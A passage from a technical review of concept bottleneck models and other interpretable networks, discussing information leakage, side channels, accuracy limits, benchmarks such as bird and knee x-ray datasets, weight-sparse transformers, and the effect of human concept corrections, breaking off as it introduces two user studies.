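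Per-image labels weakened this shortcut. Location accuracy rose to 46% for the body and 39% for wings, but it fell to 59% for the head and bill and was only 8% for tails. Earlier studies had found similar behavior with less direct methods. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* mapped the pixels that most affected each concept's score, and the pixels for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird. Such maps can mislead, as that paper acknowledges, whereas the patch model's design determines exactly which pixels produce each score.

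### Blurring the evidence

If a score for "red wing" depends on the wing, blurring the wing should lower it. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that each attribute describes. The concept embedding model's scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.034. Blurring a random part of the picture lowered them by half as much. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user comparing the concept scores before and after would see almost nothing to explain the change.

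The patch model reacted much more strongly. On its scale from −1 to 1, blurring the relevant part lowered the score by 0.437 on average, and blurring a random part lowered it by 0.082. But the model again depended on the head. Blurring the head lowered the scores for head attributes by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for their attributes by only 0.135.

The audit didn't test human corrections, but it gives a reason to expect trouble with them. If the score for "curved beak" reflects the species as a whole, the label predictor has learned to treat that score as evidence of species. A birder who corrects the score after looking at the beak supplies information about the beak itself, which is not what the label predictor learned to use.

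### How much the attributes can explain

The audit covers one dataset, and the same comparison gives a different result for the knee x-rays. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* gave a predictor the true values of all ten x-ray concepts, and the predictor's error was 0.16, compared with 0.42 for the joint bottleneck. The ten concepts therefore contain more than enough information for the bottleneck to reach its accuracy without leakage. It may still leak, since the same kind of model leaked heavily when it had only one concept.

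On the bird dataset, the true attributes support about 37.5% accuracy, while the bottleneck models reach 70% to 80%, so the concepts shown to the user don't explain all of the reported accuracy. Some of the unexplained part may come from legitimate detail that the crowdworkers didn't record. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that leakage isn't necessarily a fault when the concept list is incomplete.

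Koh's 2.4-point gap is therefore between two models that can both use the bird's whole appearance. If 37.5% were the highest accuracy possible from visible attributes, a model that used only those attributes would be 45 points less accurate than the same 82.5% network. Better annotations would probably narrow that 45-point gap, but no one has yet produced them for the whole dataset.

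## Should the extra information be removed or kept?

Many researchers want to stop concept scores from carrying anything beyond the named concepts. If a model relies on extra information hidden in the scores, a user who reads only the concepts can't work out how it reached its answer. Correcting a score also has unpredictable effects, because the correction can overwrite that information and switch the model to a wrong answer, as in the red-wing example.

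Hidden information can also conceal a shortcut. Suppose most of the severe knee cases in a training set came from one hospital, whose scanner leaves a faint mark on its images. An encoder could raise the bone-spur score slightly whenever it detects the mark. The model would then appear to be judging bone spurs when it was partly detecting the hospital, and someone reading its concept scores could not tell why it failed on images from elsewhere.

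### Passing on only yes or no

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use hard concepts, which means that the label predictor accepts only yes-or-no answers. They train it on the true concepts, so it never sees a score such as 0.83 and can't learn a code based on one. For a new image, the model draws 200 complete lists of answers according to the encoder's probabilities and averages the label predictor's outputs:

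p(y | x) ≈ average of p(y | c) over the lists c drawn from p(c | x)

Drawing each answer separately can produce impossible lists. If a blurred animal is equally likely to have fur or scales, half of the lists will contain both or neither. An autoregressive encoder avoids this by predicting the concepts one at a time, using the image and the answers already drawn:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · p(c₃ | x, c₁, c₂) · …

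Once the encoder has sampled "fur", it can give "scales" a probability near zero. Corrections also have to affect earlier answers, so when a user sets "scales" to yes, the model weights each sampled list of answers by the probability the encoder gave "scales" after the earlier answers in that list. If that probability was 1% after "fur" and 90% after "no fur", a list with fur counts one ninetieth as much as one without.

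The table shows the results on the birds. The last column is the share of photographs on which a model got all 112 attributes right.

| Model | Species accuracy | All attributes right |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous scores, independent training | 72.8% | 48.1% |
| Continuous scores, joint training | 82.7% | 47.9% |
| The same with less weight on attributes | 82.1% | 0.1% |
| Hard concepts | 79.5% | 68.0% |
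| Hard concepts, autoregressive encoder | 81.7% | 81.4% |

The autoregressive model was only one point less accurate than the best joint model. Its accuracy rose when users corrected its concepts, while the joint models got worse as users corrected more. Havasi and colleagues found no loss on a second task, predicting a hospital warning score from concepts such as "severe fever", where the autoregressive model reached 48.5% and the best joint model 48.0%.

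Besides the loss in accuracy, the autoregressive model took about five times as long to train as the joint model on the bird data. Its label predictor was also a small neural network instead of a linear layer, so a user could no longer read the rule from a table of weights.

The bird result probably makes hard concepts look better than they are. The autoregressive model got every attribute right about as often as it got the species right, as one would expect if it inferred the species-level attributes from the species. Hard concepts prevent a model from encoding extra information in the decimals of a score, but they don't ensure that it predicts wing color from the wing.

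### The case for keeping some of it

Both of Havasi's main tests used complete concept sets. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept sets are usually incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every property a future task will need. If "scales" is missing from the list, a strict model may be unable to recognize reptiles however well it is trained.

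Havasi and colleagues accept this point. When the set of concepts is incomplete, they add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no units, and the user can choose whether a prediction uses it. The disagreement is over whether a model that relies on such information can still be described as basing its decisions on its concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls some leakage benign. Suppose the model represents each concept in two parts: c̄ᵢ, which changes when a user corrects the concept, and a residual rᵢ, which doesn't. Together, the residuals form r. Benign leakage must meet two conditions.

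Sufficiency: I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

Localization: I(y; c̄ᵢ | everything else in the bottleneck) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | the other true concepts)

Sufficiency means that the residuals contain whatever the image reveals about the label beyond the true concepts. Localization means that the part a user can correct is as informative about the label as the concept itself. For example, with four equally common species, two of which have red wings, the wing-color part should carry the 1 bit that wing color provides. If the photograph is enough to identify the species, the residuals should carry the other bit.

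To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss, the label penalty after every concept has been set to its true value:

L_int = Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ, with all concepts set to cᵢ)), yᵢ)

If the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest value this loss can reach is the remaining uncertainty about the label:

H(y | c, r) = H(y | c) − I(y; r | c)

Training can't change H(y | c), which depends only on the data. It can lower the loss only by raising I(y; r | c), which moves the model toward sufficiency.

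The loss doesn't enforce localization directly. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using the true concept values supplied in training is simpler than predicting the same concepts again and storing them elsewhere. In one experiment that supports this, an ordinary network trained with the new loss, but with no penalty for wrong concepts, learned to represent concepts in the units that training had overwritten with their true values. Those units predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%.

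### The test with 22 attributes

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on the bird data using only 22 of the 112 attributes. The strict model was an independently trained bottleneck. The other model had the same 22 attributes plus 500 unnamed units and was trained with the new loss.

The strict model was 47.61% accurate and the model with extra units 73.31%. They predicted the attributes about equally well, with AUCs of 93.90% and 93.65%. Corrections also improved the accuracy of the model with extra units, and after enough of them it was more accurate than the strict model with all 22 attributes corrected. Corrections barely helped it when it was trained without the new loss.

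This is strong evidence that extra information can coexist with useful corrections, but weaker evidence that missing attributes force a strict model to lose accuracy. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test and also measures how well a linear classifier does when given the true attributes. Its second dataset has 50 kinds of animal and keeps nine of 85 attributes.

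| Model | Birds, 22 attributes | Animals, 9 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the true attributes | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Bottleneck with hard concepts | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Marcou and colleagues' model with a side channel | 68.2% | 91.8% |

On the animal dataset, a linear classifier given the true attributes is still 16 points less accurate than the ordinary network, so the attribute list lacks useful information. On the bird dataset, the true attributes are enough for 84.9% accuracy, well above the ordinary network, so the strict model's low score must come largely from attributes that it misread or that the photograph didn't show.

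A short list makes such errors more damaging. If a model misreads one of 112 attributes, the rest can often still identify the species, but one mistake among 22 may point to a different bird. If a model read each of 22 attributes correctly 97% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 22 right on only about half of the photographs (0.97²² ≈ 0.51). Better attribute predictions might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy without a side channel.

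### What the largest weights leave out

Espinosa Zarlenga also asked whether the larger model uses the attributes in the same way as the strict one. Both have a linear label predictor, which gives each input a weight for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five inputs with the largest weights for a species. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. Without the new loss, the larger model shared only 2.01 with the strict one.

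The overlap shows that the new loss gives the attributes a prominent role, but it doesn't show that the decision depends mainly on them. Suppose a photograph contains five attributes, each with a weight of 2, which together add 10 to a species' score. If the 500 unnamed units each have a weight of 0.1 and a value of 1, they add 50, although none appears among the five largest weights. The weights are also hard to compare because an attribute score can't exceed 1, while the value of an unnamed unit has no such limit, so a small weight on an unnamed unit can have a large effect.

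The accuracy figures suggest the unnamed units matter a great deal. The larger model must be right and the strict model wrong on at least 25.7% of the photographs. Some of this difference could come from better use of the same attribute scores, but most of it probably comes from information outside the 22 attributes. A user who looked only at the five largest weights would not see the effect of that information.

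Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concept set is incomplete, strict models can't fully explain their predictions either. This conflates two kinds of explanation. A strict model's nine attributes may not explain why an animal is a fox, but they can fully explain why the model answered "fox". A model with a side channel gives up the second kind of explanation for higher accuracy.

The reply to the worry about shortcuts is correct that all neural networks can learn them, but one reason to build a bottleneck was to make them harder to use. In Koh's test, which changed the backgrounds of bird images, the bottleneck models kept much more of their accuracy than the standard network did. A wide side channel would give the model another way to use the background.

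Leakage scores don't settle whether the extra information should be removed, because they are a poor guide to whether corrections will work. In *Measuring What Matters*, a probabilistic bottleneck, which represents each concept by a range of possible vectors, had the highest leakage of the four models. Yet Espinosa Zarlenga found that such models respond to corrections about as well as strict ones, or better.

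### Corrections that make the answer worse

The new loss trains the model for the case where a user has corrected every concept, but a birder is more likely to correct two or three. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, study what happens when a user corrects only some of the concepts.

They first prove that a correction can do harm even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. In a version of their example, the label is c + 10u, where c is a listed concept, u is an unlisted one, and each is 0 or 1. The side channel stores 0 if u equals the encoder's guess for c, and 1 otherwise. The label predictor can combine this number with the guess to recover u.

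Suppose the true values are c = 1 and u = 0, but the encoder predicts c = 0. This prediction equals u, so the side channel stores 0. The model correctly recovers u = 0 and predicts a label of 0, which is 1 below the true label. If a user then corrects c to 1, the side channel still holds 0, so the model decodes u as 1 too and predicts 11, which increases the error from 1 to 10.

If the encoder is wrong 1% of the time, the side channel falls only 0.08 bits short of the 1 bit that sufficiency requires. Increasing the 10 in the formula can make the harm arbitrarily large.

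The proof weakens the case for benign leakage less than it may seem to. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that the two conditions can't guarantee useful corrections, because their usefulness also depends on the label predictor. The new loss would also penalize this model, since correcting its only concept corrects them all.

The bird experiments are more troubling. Verghese and colleagues chose 80 different sets of 50 attributes, trained models with side channels on each, and corrected the attributes in 512 random orders. With the new loss, correcting all 50 attributes lowered the average label penalty slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders the penalty was at some point higher than before any correction.

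The average harm was small. At the worst stage, the penalty was 0.0054 higher than at the start. If the penalty is cross-entropy, the usual choice for such a task, this is like lowering the probability given to the right species from 80% to about 79.6%. These figures are averages over many photographs, so a correction could harm an individual prediction much more.

Verghese and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a monotonic loss, which penalizes the model whenever one more correction makes the prediction worse:

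max(0, label penalty after the correction − label penalty before it)

This cut the average worst harm to 0.0004 and the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4%. Accuracy stayed close to 78% throughout, but the attribute predictions got slightly worse. Their squared error was 0.141 without either loss, 0.156 with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss and 0.146 with both.

In the example above, the harm arises because the side channel stays the same when the concept changes. Marcou and colleagues therefore let corrections change the side channel too. Their model learns how the concept scores and the unnamed scores vary together. For one concept and one unnamed unit,

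change in the unit's score = (covariance / variance of the concept's score) × change in the concept's score

If the concept's score has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 2 with the unit's score, raising the concept's score by 3 raises the unit's score by 1.5. On the birds with 22 attributes, correcting all the attributes raised the model's accuracy from 68.2% to more than 90%. The model still needed a loss like Espinosa Zarlenga's. When it was trained with 500 unnamed units and without that loss, corrections left its accuracy almost unchanged.

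### Switching the side channel off

None of these tests measures how often the unnamed units decide the answer. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) proposes a direct test, which replaces the side channel's output with a fixed value, such as its average over the training images. The sidechannel independence score is the share of inputs on which the model's answer stays the same.

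If 600 of 1,000 test answers stay the same, the score is 60%. Debot and Marra's uncertainty formula gives a 95% interval of about 56% to 64%, wider than the 58% to 62% printed in their paper.

Their score differs from the completeness score of Havasi and colleagues, which estimates how much of the information about the label is in the concepts:

completeness = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

A model can have a completeness of 1 without using its concepts. This happens if the concepts determine the label, but the label predictor gives them all a weight of zero and relies on one unnamed unit that contains the same information. The independence score would then be low, and a user couldn't see how any concept affected the answer.

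A model that responds well to corrections isn't necessarily independent of its side channel either. Debot and Marra point out that a model can rely heavily on both its concepts and its side channel. They found low independence scores in several kinds of model trained only for accuracy. Scores were low even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the concepts named both digits, so the side channel wasn't needed.

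They then added a training penalty for differences between the model's predictions with the side channel on and off. On celebrity faces, they compared the most accurate linear models trained with and without the penalty to predict whether a person is young. The penalty shifted most of the total weight from unnamed units to named attributes, such as gray hair, while accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. At least some reliance on side channels therefore comes from how the model is trained and can be removed with little loss of accuracy.

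The penalty worked less well when the rule from concepts to label was too simple for the task. A linear layer can't add two digits from their identities, so linear models could not combine high accuracy with independence. A flexible label predictor could, but users can't easily read it. A side channel may make up for an overly simple rule as well as for missing concepts, and adding concepts would not fix the rule.

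Both sides accept that an incomplete concept set can limit accuracy, that a side channel can supply the missing information, and that an uncontrolled side channel can make corrections useless. They disagree about whether good corrections and similar weights are enough to call the resulting model interpretable.

The independence score could help settle this for the model with 22 attributes and 500 unnamed units, but Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't report it. If switching off the units reduced the model's accuracy from 73.3% to the strict model's 47.6%, at least 25.7% of its answers would change, so its score could be at most about 74%. A score near 74% would mean the units mostly change answers that the attributes alone would get wrong, which would support keeping them. A much lower score would mean the units often determine the answer even where the attributes would have been enough. The test would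 have to use yes-or-no attributes, because otherwise the attribute scores could still contain the extra information after the units were switched off.

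## Why the reported cost is so often a few percentage points

Without a side channel, a concept bottleneck's accuracy is limited by how much information its concepts contain about the label, regardless of the training method. Accuracy can fall by two or three points just because a few classes share a description. Published losses also stay small for several other reasons, some of which have little to do with how well the concepts explain the label.

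### The limit on a bottleneck's accuracy

Let C be the values that the label predictor receives, X the whole input and y the label. For a given C, the best guess is the most probable label, which is right with probability max_y P(y | C). The highest possible accuracy is the average of this probability over all inputs:

E[max_y P(y | C)]

The model computes C from X, so the probability of a label given C is an average over the inputs that produce C:

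P(y | C) = E[P(y | X) | C] ≤ E[maxₖ P(k | X) | C]

This holds for every label, including the most probable one. Averaging both sides over C gives

E[max_y P(y | C)] ≤ E[max_y P(y | X)]

The best possible bottleneck therefore can't be more accurate than the best possible predictor that uses the whole input.

Suppose two equally common photographs produce the same concepts. The first shows species A with probability 0.9, and the second shows species B with probability 0.8. Someone who sees the photographs is right 85% of the time. Someone who sees only the concepts should always guess A, which is right 55% of the time (the average of 0.9 and 0.2). If A were instead the more likely species in both photographs, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, both people would guess A and be right 75% of the time.

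The two limits are equal when all inputs with the same concepts also have the same best guess. This is a weaker condition than completeness, because the concepts can omit details that would change only how confident the guess should be. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) makes a similar point more generally, that many irreversible ways of processing an input leave the lowest possible error unchanged.

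The limit doesn't apply once a person corrects the concepts, because they may know something the photograph doesn't show. It also describes ideal predictors, while real models learn from limited data. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the inequality for two classes, then show that simplifying the input can still help a real classifier. In one of their models, each class is a cloud of points around a center, and the classifier estimates the centers from examples. With 1,000 input values, 100 training examples per class, and centers four standard deviations apart, their formula gives an error of about 9.2%. Reducing the input to 100 values without moving the centers closer together lowers the error to 3.0%, and the lowest possible error is 2.3%. A similar effect may help explain why Koh's x-ray bottleneck had slightly less error than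 the standard network.

### Shared descriptions and misread concepts

Imagine 200 equally common bird species, each with its own fixed description, except for five pairs of species that share one. A bottleneck that reads every concept correctly always identifies the 190 species with their own description. It can only guess between the two species in each pair, so its accuracy is

(190 + 10 × 0.5) / 200 = 97.5%

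If the photographs are enough to tell all 200 species apart and the species are equally common, the bottleneck lowers accuracy by 2.5 points. Its highest possible accuracy is then the number of different descriptions divided by the number of species, here 195/200. Ten species that shared one description would lower accuracy by 4.5 points. The loss is smaller when species that share a description are not equally common. If one species in each pair were nine times as common as the other, always guessing the common one would be wrong on only a tenth of the pair's photographs, and the five pairs would lower accuracy by 0.5 points.

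Misread concepts add to the loss in accuracy. The table assumes 112 attributes with independent errors. In the third column, a single wrong attribute produces the wrong species. In the last column, the species descriptions differ enough that the label predictor can still identify the right species with up to five wrong attributes.

| Pairs sharing a description | No attribute errors | 0.1% of attributes wrong, none tolerated | 3% wrong, up to five tolerated |
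|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 89.4% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 87.2% | 85.7% |
| 20 | 90.0% | 80.5% | 79.1% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 44.7% | 43.9% |

Keeping the loss to two or three points requires a nearly complete concept list and very few harmful errors. Real errors do less damage than independent ones would because they cluster in the same photographs. If 3% of attributes were wrong independently, only about 3% of photographs would have all 112 attributes right, but Havasi and colleagues measured 48% for a jointly trained bird model.

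Concept errors reduce accuracy more when the answer depends on every concept. *Measuring What Matters* includes a test in which a model checks Sudoku boards against 27 conditions, one for each row, column and block. Lowering the image resolution made the detector for each condition only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one mistake rose from a quarter to more than half. The share of boards that a standard bottleneck could judge without help at 99% accuracy fell from 79.8% to 58.8%. The bottleneck has a large advantage on this task because the concepts define it. An ordinary network managed only 2.6% at the higher resolution, probably because it had to learn the whole rule at once.

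A missing concept does less harm if the listed concepts partly reveal it. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) derive the accuracy limit for concepts that follow bell curves and have linear effects. Their formula separates the contributions of known concepts, unknown concepts, and the way the two vary together. They also describe how a missing concept can make the known ones seem contradictory. For example, a traveler on the Earth's surface who gets closer to the North Pole gets farther from the South Pole, but one who descends below the surface can get closer to both. Someone whose only concepts are the two distances can't make sense of this without adding depth.

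### What keeps published gaps small

Researchers tend to test bottlenecks on tasks that people already describe in concepts. *Measuring What Matters* counted the datasets used in 123 papers published since 2020. CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, appears in 72 of them, and a collection of animal photographs with 85 ready-made attributes appears in 22. Birders already identify species by wing color and beak shape, so a concept list for birds is likely to leave out less than a list for kinds of street. This choice of tasks probably lowers the average published accuracy loss, but nobody has tested bottlenecks on a representative sample of tasks to confirm this. The loss of nearly 12 percentage points on Places365, a dataset of scenes, is consistent with such an effect.

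The effect of labels that identify the class is easier to measure. *Measuring What Matters* trained a bottleneck on 25 of the bird species, using the original annotations of each photograph instead of one list shared by all photographs of a species. The model was 39.6% accurate with its own concept predictions and 70.6% accurate when given the annotated value of every concept. A Label-free CBM reached 84.8% on the same species. The experiment was a single training run on about 1,400 photographs, so the exact figures are uncertain. The larger bird audit by Saralajew and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

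Tuning for task accuracy also reduces the reported loss. Joint training recovered about two thirds of the accuracy loss on the bird dataset in Koh et al.'s study. Trying many settings and publishing the best one can reduce the reported loss further, but the size of that effect has not been measured.

Strong pretrained encoders probably help because their features already separate the classes well, so imperfect concept scores still preserve most of the separation. This is partly an inference, because Tapli and colleagues changed both the encoder and the source of the concept scores when they nearly eliminated their accuracy gap. With a linear concept layer, even random concepts can preserve much of the separation. *VLG-CBM* gives an upper limit on the squared error, which 384 random concepts reduce by three quarters for a network with 512 features.

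Leakage can raise the limit itself, because C in the formula stands for the numbers the label predictor receives, regardless of what they are called. Almudévar and colleagues measured this effect directly with their pictures of simple objects.

The last cause is that when a network makes very few errors, a simpler model can make several times as many and still lose only a few points of accuracy. Frosst and Hinton's distilled tree made more than four times as many errors as the network on both handwritten digits and the Letter data, but it lost 2.5 points on the digits and 14.9 on Letter. The losses differ mostly because the networks' own error rates were 0.8% on the digits and 4.1% on Letter.

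### Robots with a known rule

On real photographs, these causes occur together. In June 2026, *Measuring What Matters* introduced synthetic benchmarks that let researchers change one cause at a time. In the main test, a model sorts small pictures of robots into two fictional types, Glorps and Drents. A known rule combines features such as head shape, antennae and pointed feet into a score that sets the probability of each type. A model given every feature could be 99% accurate.

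An ordinary network reached 88% accuracy. The table compares it with two kinds of concept model for five concept lists. The first list contains concepts from the true rule. The second imitates annotators who have seen only six of the ten foot shapes and list those six instead of "pointed" and "flat". For the other three lists, which are automatic, the standard model is a Label-free CBM.

| Concept list | Standard bottleneck | Points lost | Concept embedding model | Points lost |
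|---|---|---|---|---|
| True concepts | 84.5% | 3.5 | 84.2% | 3.8 |
| Annotators' list | 77.6% | 10.4 | 85.8% | 2.2 |
| Annotators' list, labeled by CLIP | 71.9% | 16.1 | 84.8% | 3.2 |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 15.3 | 85.3% | 2.7 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 13.8 | 83.8% | 4.2 |

How much accuracy the standard bottleneck loses depends heavily on the concept list, but the concept embedding model loses two to four points with every list, good or bad. A researcher who tested only the concept embedding model would report a small loss each time and learn almost nothing about the quality of the concepts.

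Setting every concept to its correct value raised the standard bottleneck's accuracy to 92.0% with the true concepts, above the ordinary network, but only to 85.7% with the annotators' list, because that list lacked some foot shapes. About 40% of the test robots had feet of a shape that was visible in the image but not on the list. With the annotators' list, the corrected model was right on 77% of those robots and 92% of the others.

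On the automatic lists, replacing the Label-free CBM's concept scores with the true concept values made it less accurate. To find out why, the researchers replaced the scores with the model's own yes-or-no answers, which left every stated concept unchanged. Accuracy on the affected robots fell by 5.2 to 11.3 points. This accounted for most or all of the drop that the true values had caused. The model had therefore been relying on information in the exact scores that the yes-or-no answers left out.

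The robot task is much simpler than real tasks, and the paper warns that its accuracies may be too optimistic for real data. The experiment is better evidence of what causes a loss in accuracy than of how large that loss will be in a hospital.

### A small loss in recognizing pain in sheep

A clinical scale for sheep lists facial signs of pain, such as a partly closed eye or a rotated ear. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, built a bottleneck that scores eight states of the ears, eyes and nose, then predicts one of three pain levels from those eight numbers. They measured agreement with the correct levels by Cohen's kappa:

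κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa was 0.609 for an ordinary network and 0.524 for the bottleneck. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points, from 83.1% to 80.4%. But always answering "no pain" would be right for 69% of these images, so the bottleneck lost about a fifth of the network's 14-point advantage over that guess. Results varied across the five test splits, with a standard deviation in kappa of 0.046 for the network and 0.077 for the bottleneck, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

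Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a pain detector's concept predictions, because most facial regions look normal and the rare states matter most. The model named the right state for 80.1% of regions, while always naming each region's most common state would have been right for 86.9%. But the model recognized 59% of partly closed eyes, which make up only 14% of the eyes in the data. Averaged equally over the seven states with enough examples, its recognition rate was 56.3%, compared with 42.9% for always naming the most common state.

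Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán then trained the same bottleneck without concept labels. Concept accuracy fell to 10.9%, but kappa was practically unchanged at 0.528. The eight scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after, and no one could have detected this from the pain results alone.

The size of the loss also depended on the choice between two working versions. The main version shares information between parts of the face before scoring the state of each one. Removing this step raised concept accuracy from 80.1% to 91.1% but lowered kappa to 0.446, which would widen the gap to the ordinary network from 0.085 to 0.163. Choosing the version with the better pain score therefore nearly halves the apparent loss, partly by letting the score for an eye depend on the rest of the face.

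Even the version with concept labels misused one concept. An extended V-shaped nose indicates severe pain and appears only once in the dataset. In 12 test images that the researchers examined, the model predicted it for six of 11 noses, all of which were relaxed, and treated it as evidence of no pain. A model can therefore lose 2.7 points while using a concept to mean nearly the opposite of its name. The dataset has only 484 images, 24 of them showing severe pain, which is too few to show how well such a model would work on a farm.

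### Paying in computation instead

Some interpretable models match an ordinary model's performance but need far more computation, so a table of accuracies shows no loss. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

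They then looked for circuits, the smallest sets of connected parts that could perform simple tasks. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one unit detects an opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later step copies that record to the end of the text. The circuit has nine connections. Across 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

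At a fixed size, removing weights makes a model less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and easier to interpret, so increasing the size can recover the lost performance. However, these sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the leading models.

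A smaller circuit may not accurately describe how the model works. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post from February 2026, Jacob Drori reproduced the smaller circuits but also ran the search on a nonsense task, completing sentences with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit with about 30 parts that was more than 95% accurate, although the model had never learned the task. Drori blames the search method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising.

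Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided that search by examining single weights. They counted a weight as interpretable if a short description reliably predicted where removing it would change the model's output on new text. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed this test, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models did not pass.

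Other researchers have reduced the tradeoff by limiting how many units are active at once instead of how many weights the model has. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories with only eight of 8,192 units active in each layer's main processing step. A language model described what individual units respond to, and predictions based on those descriptions were correct for 86.6% of new cases, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The sparse model's layers were eight times as wide as the ordinary model's. Across 35 models, cutting the active units from 64 to eight required layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same performance.

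Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, applied a related idea to a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The model needed 20 billion training tokens to match the performance an ordinary model reached with 3 billion. They estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times as much compute in total as it does for an ordinary model of similar ability, far less than making the weights sparse would require. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes the extra computation for weight-sparse models as substantial and reports that keeping these models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

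## Do people do better with the interpretable model?

The losses in accuracy and computation described so far are for models working alone. A bird guide or a medical tool usually advises a person, who can correct the concepts if the model is a concept bottleneck. If these corrections fix enough wrong answers, a person using a bottleneck could be more accurate than one using a slightly better network they can't correct.

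### Corrections made by a program

Koh and colleagues tested this idea without people. A program made the corrections, using the true concept values in the dataset.

For the knee x-rays, the researchers used separate validation data to measure how much correcting each of the ten concepts on its own improved the predicted grade. They then corrected the most useful concepts first, in the same order for every knee. Correcting two concepts lowered the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on the 0-to-3 scale. Before any correction, the errors of the standard network and the best bottlenecks differed by only 0.02.

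For the birds, they corrected related attributes together, because a person who looks at a wing can name its color once instead of answering a question about each possible color. The 112 attributes form 28 groups, and the program corrected the groups in random order. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups had been corrected. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* found that halving the error took corrections to 11 of the 28 groups in random order, or seven when the program started with the attributes the model was least sure about.

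The independent model, whose label predictor learns from true concepts, gained the most from corrections on both datasets. On the x-rays, it had the highest error of the three bottlenecks before any correction and the lowest once all ten concepts were correct. On the birds, corrections helped the independent and sequential models but not the usual joint model, which loses only 2.4 points of accuracy. A joint model that passed on probabilities instead of raw scores responded better to corrections, but it and the independent model both lose more accuracy than the usual joint model before any correction.

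On the x-rays, corrections helped less when the label predictor was a single linear layer, which is easier to read, than when it was a small neural network. Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

### Why these results flatter the model

The program never made a mistake, and its corrections on the bird dataset also gave the model clues to the answer, because the "true" attributes there describe the species. *A Closer Look* reports that correcting every attribute reduced the error to zero. It also describes black terns with white underparts. The dataset lists the species as having black underparts, so the program would "correct" the model to black, while a person looking at such a bird would say white. On photographs of skin conditions, about 29% of answers were still wrong after the program had corrected every concept.

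The simulation was too harsh in one respect, because it set an attribute to "absent" whenever the relevant part of the bird was hidden. When *A Closer Look* did this on photographs where the model already had every attribute right, the error rose to more than seven times its original level. A user who marks the attributes of a hidden wing as "absent" could raise the error in the same way.

The x-ray simulation is more realistic, because most of its concept values came from one radiologist's reading of each knee. Koh and colleagues take its results as a hint that a radiologist and a bottleneck model might do better together than either would alone, but they say that showing this would require studies with people.

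Real people are less reliable than the program. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 people to describe two bird photographs each. For all 28 groups of attributes, participants gave a probability for every option they thought possible. They tended to be too confident, often marking a likely option as certain. When the researchers fed these descriptions to a concept model, some corrected a wrong answer, but others caused the model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

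Even simulated corrections can make correct answers wrong. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, raising the scores of the attributes labeled as present increased bird classification accuracy from 76.46% to 83.16%. This fixed about 827 wrong answers but made about 439 correct ones wrong. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that models that gain more from correct edits also tend to lose more from incorrect ones.

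### Two studies with 705 people

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, September 2026) reports two user studies. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people sorted photographs of Le Conte's and Savannah sparrows by species. Each participant classified ten items and received no feedback on their answers.

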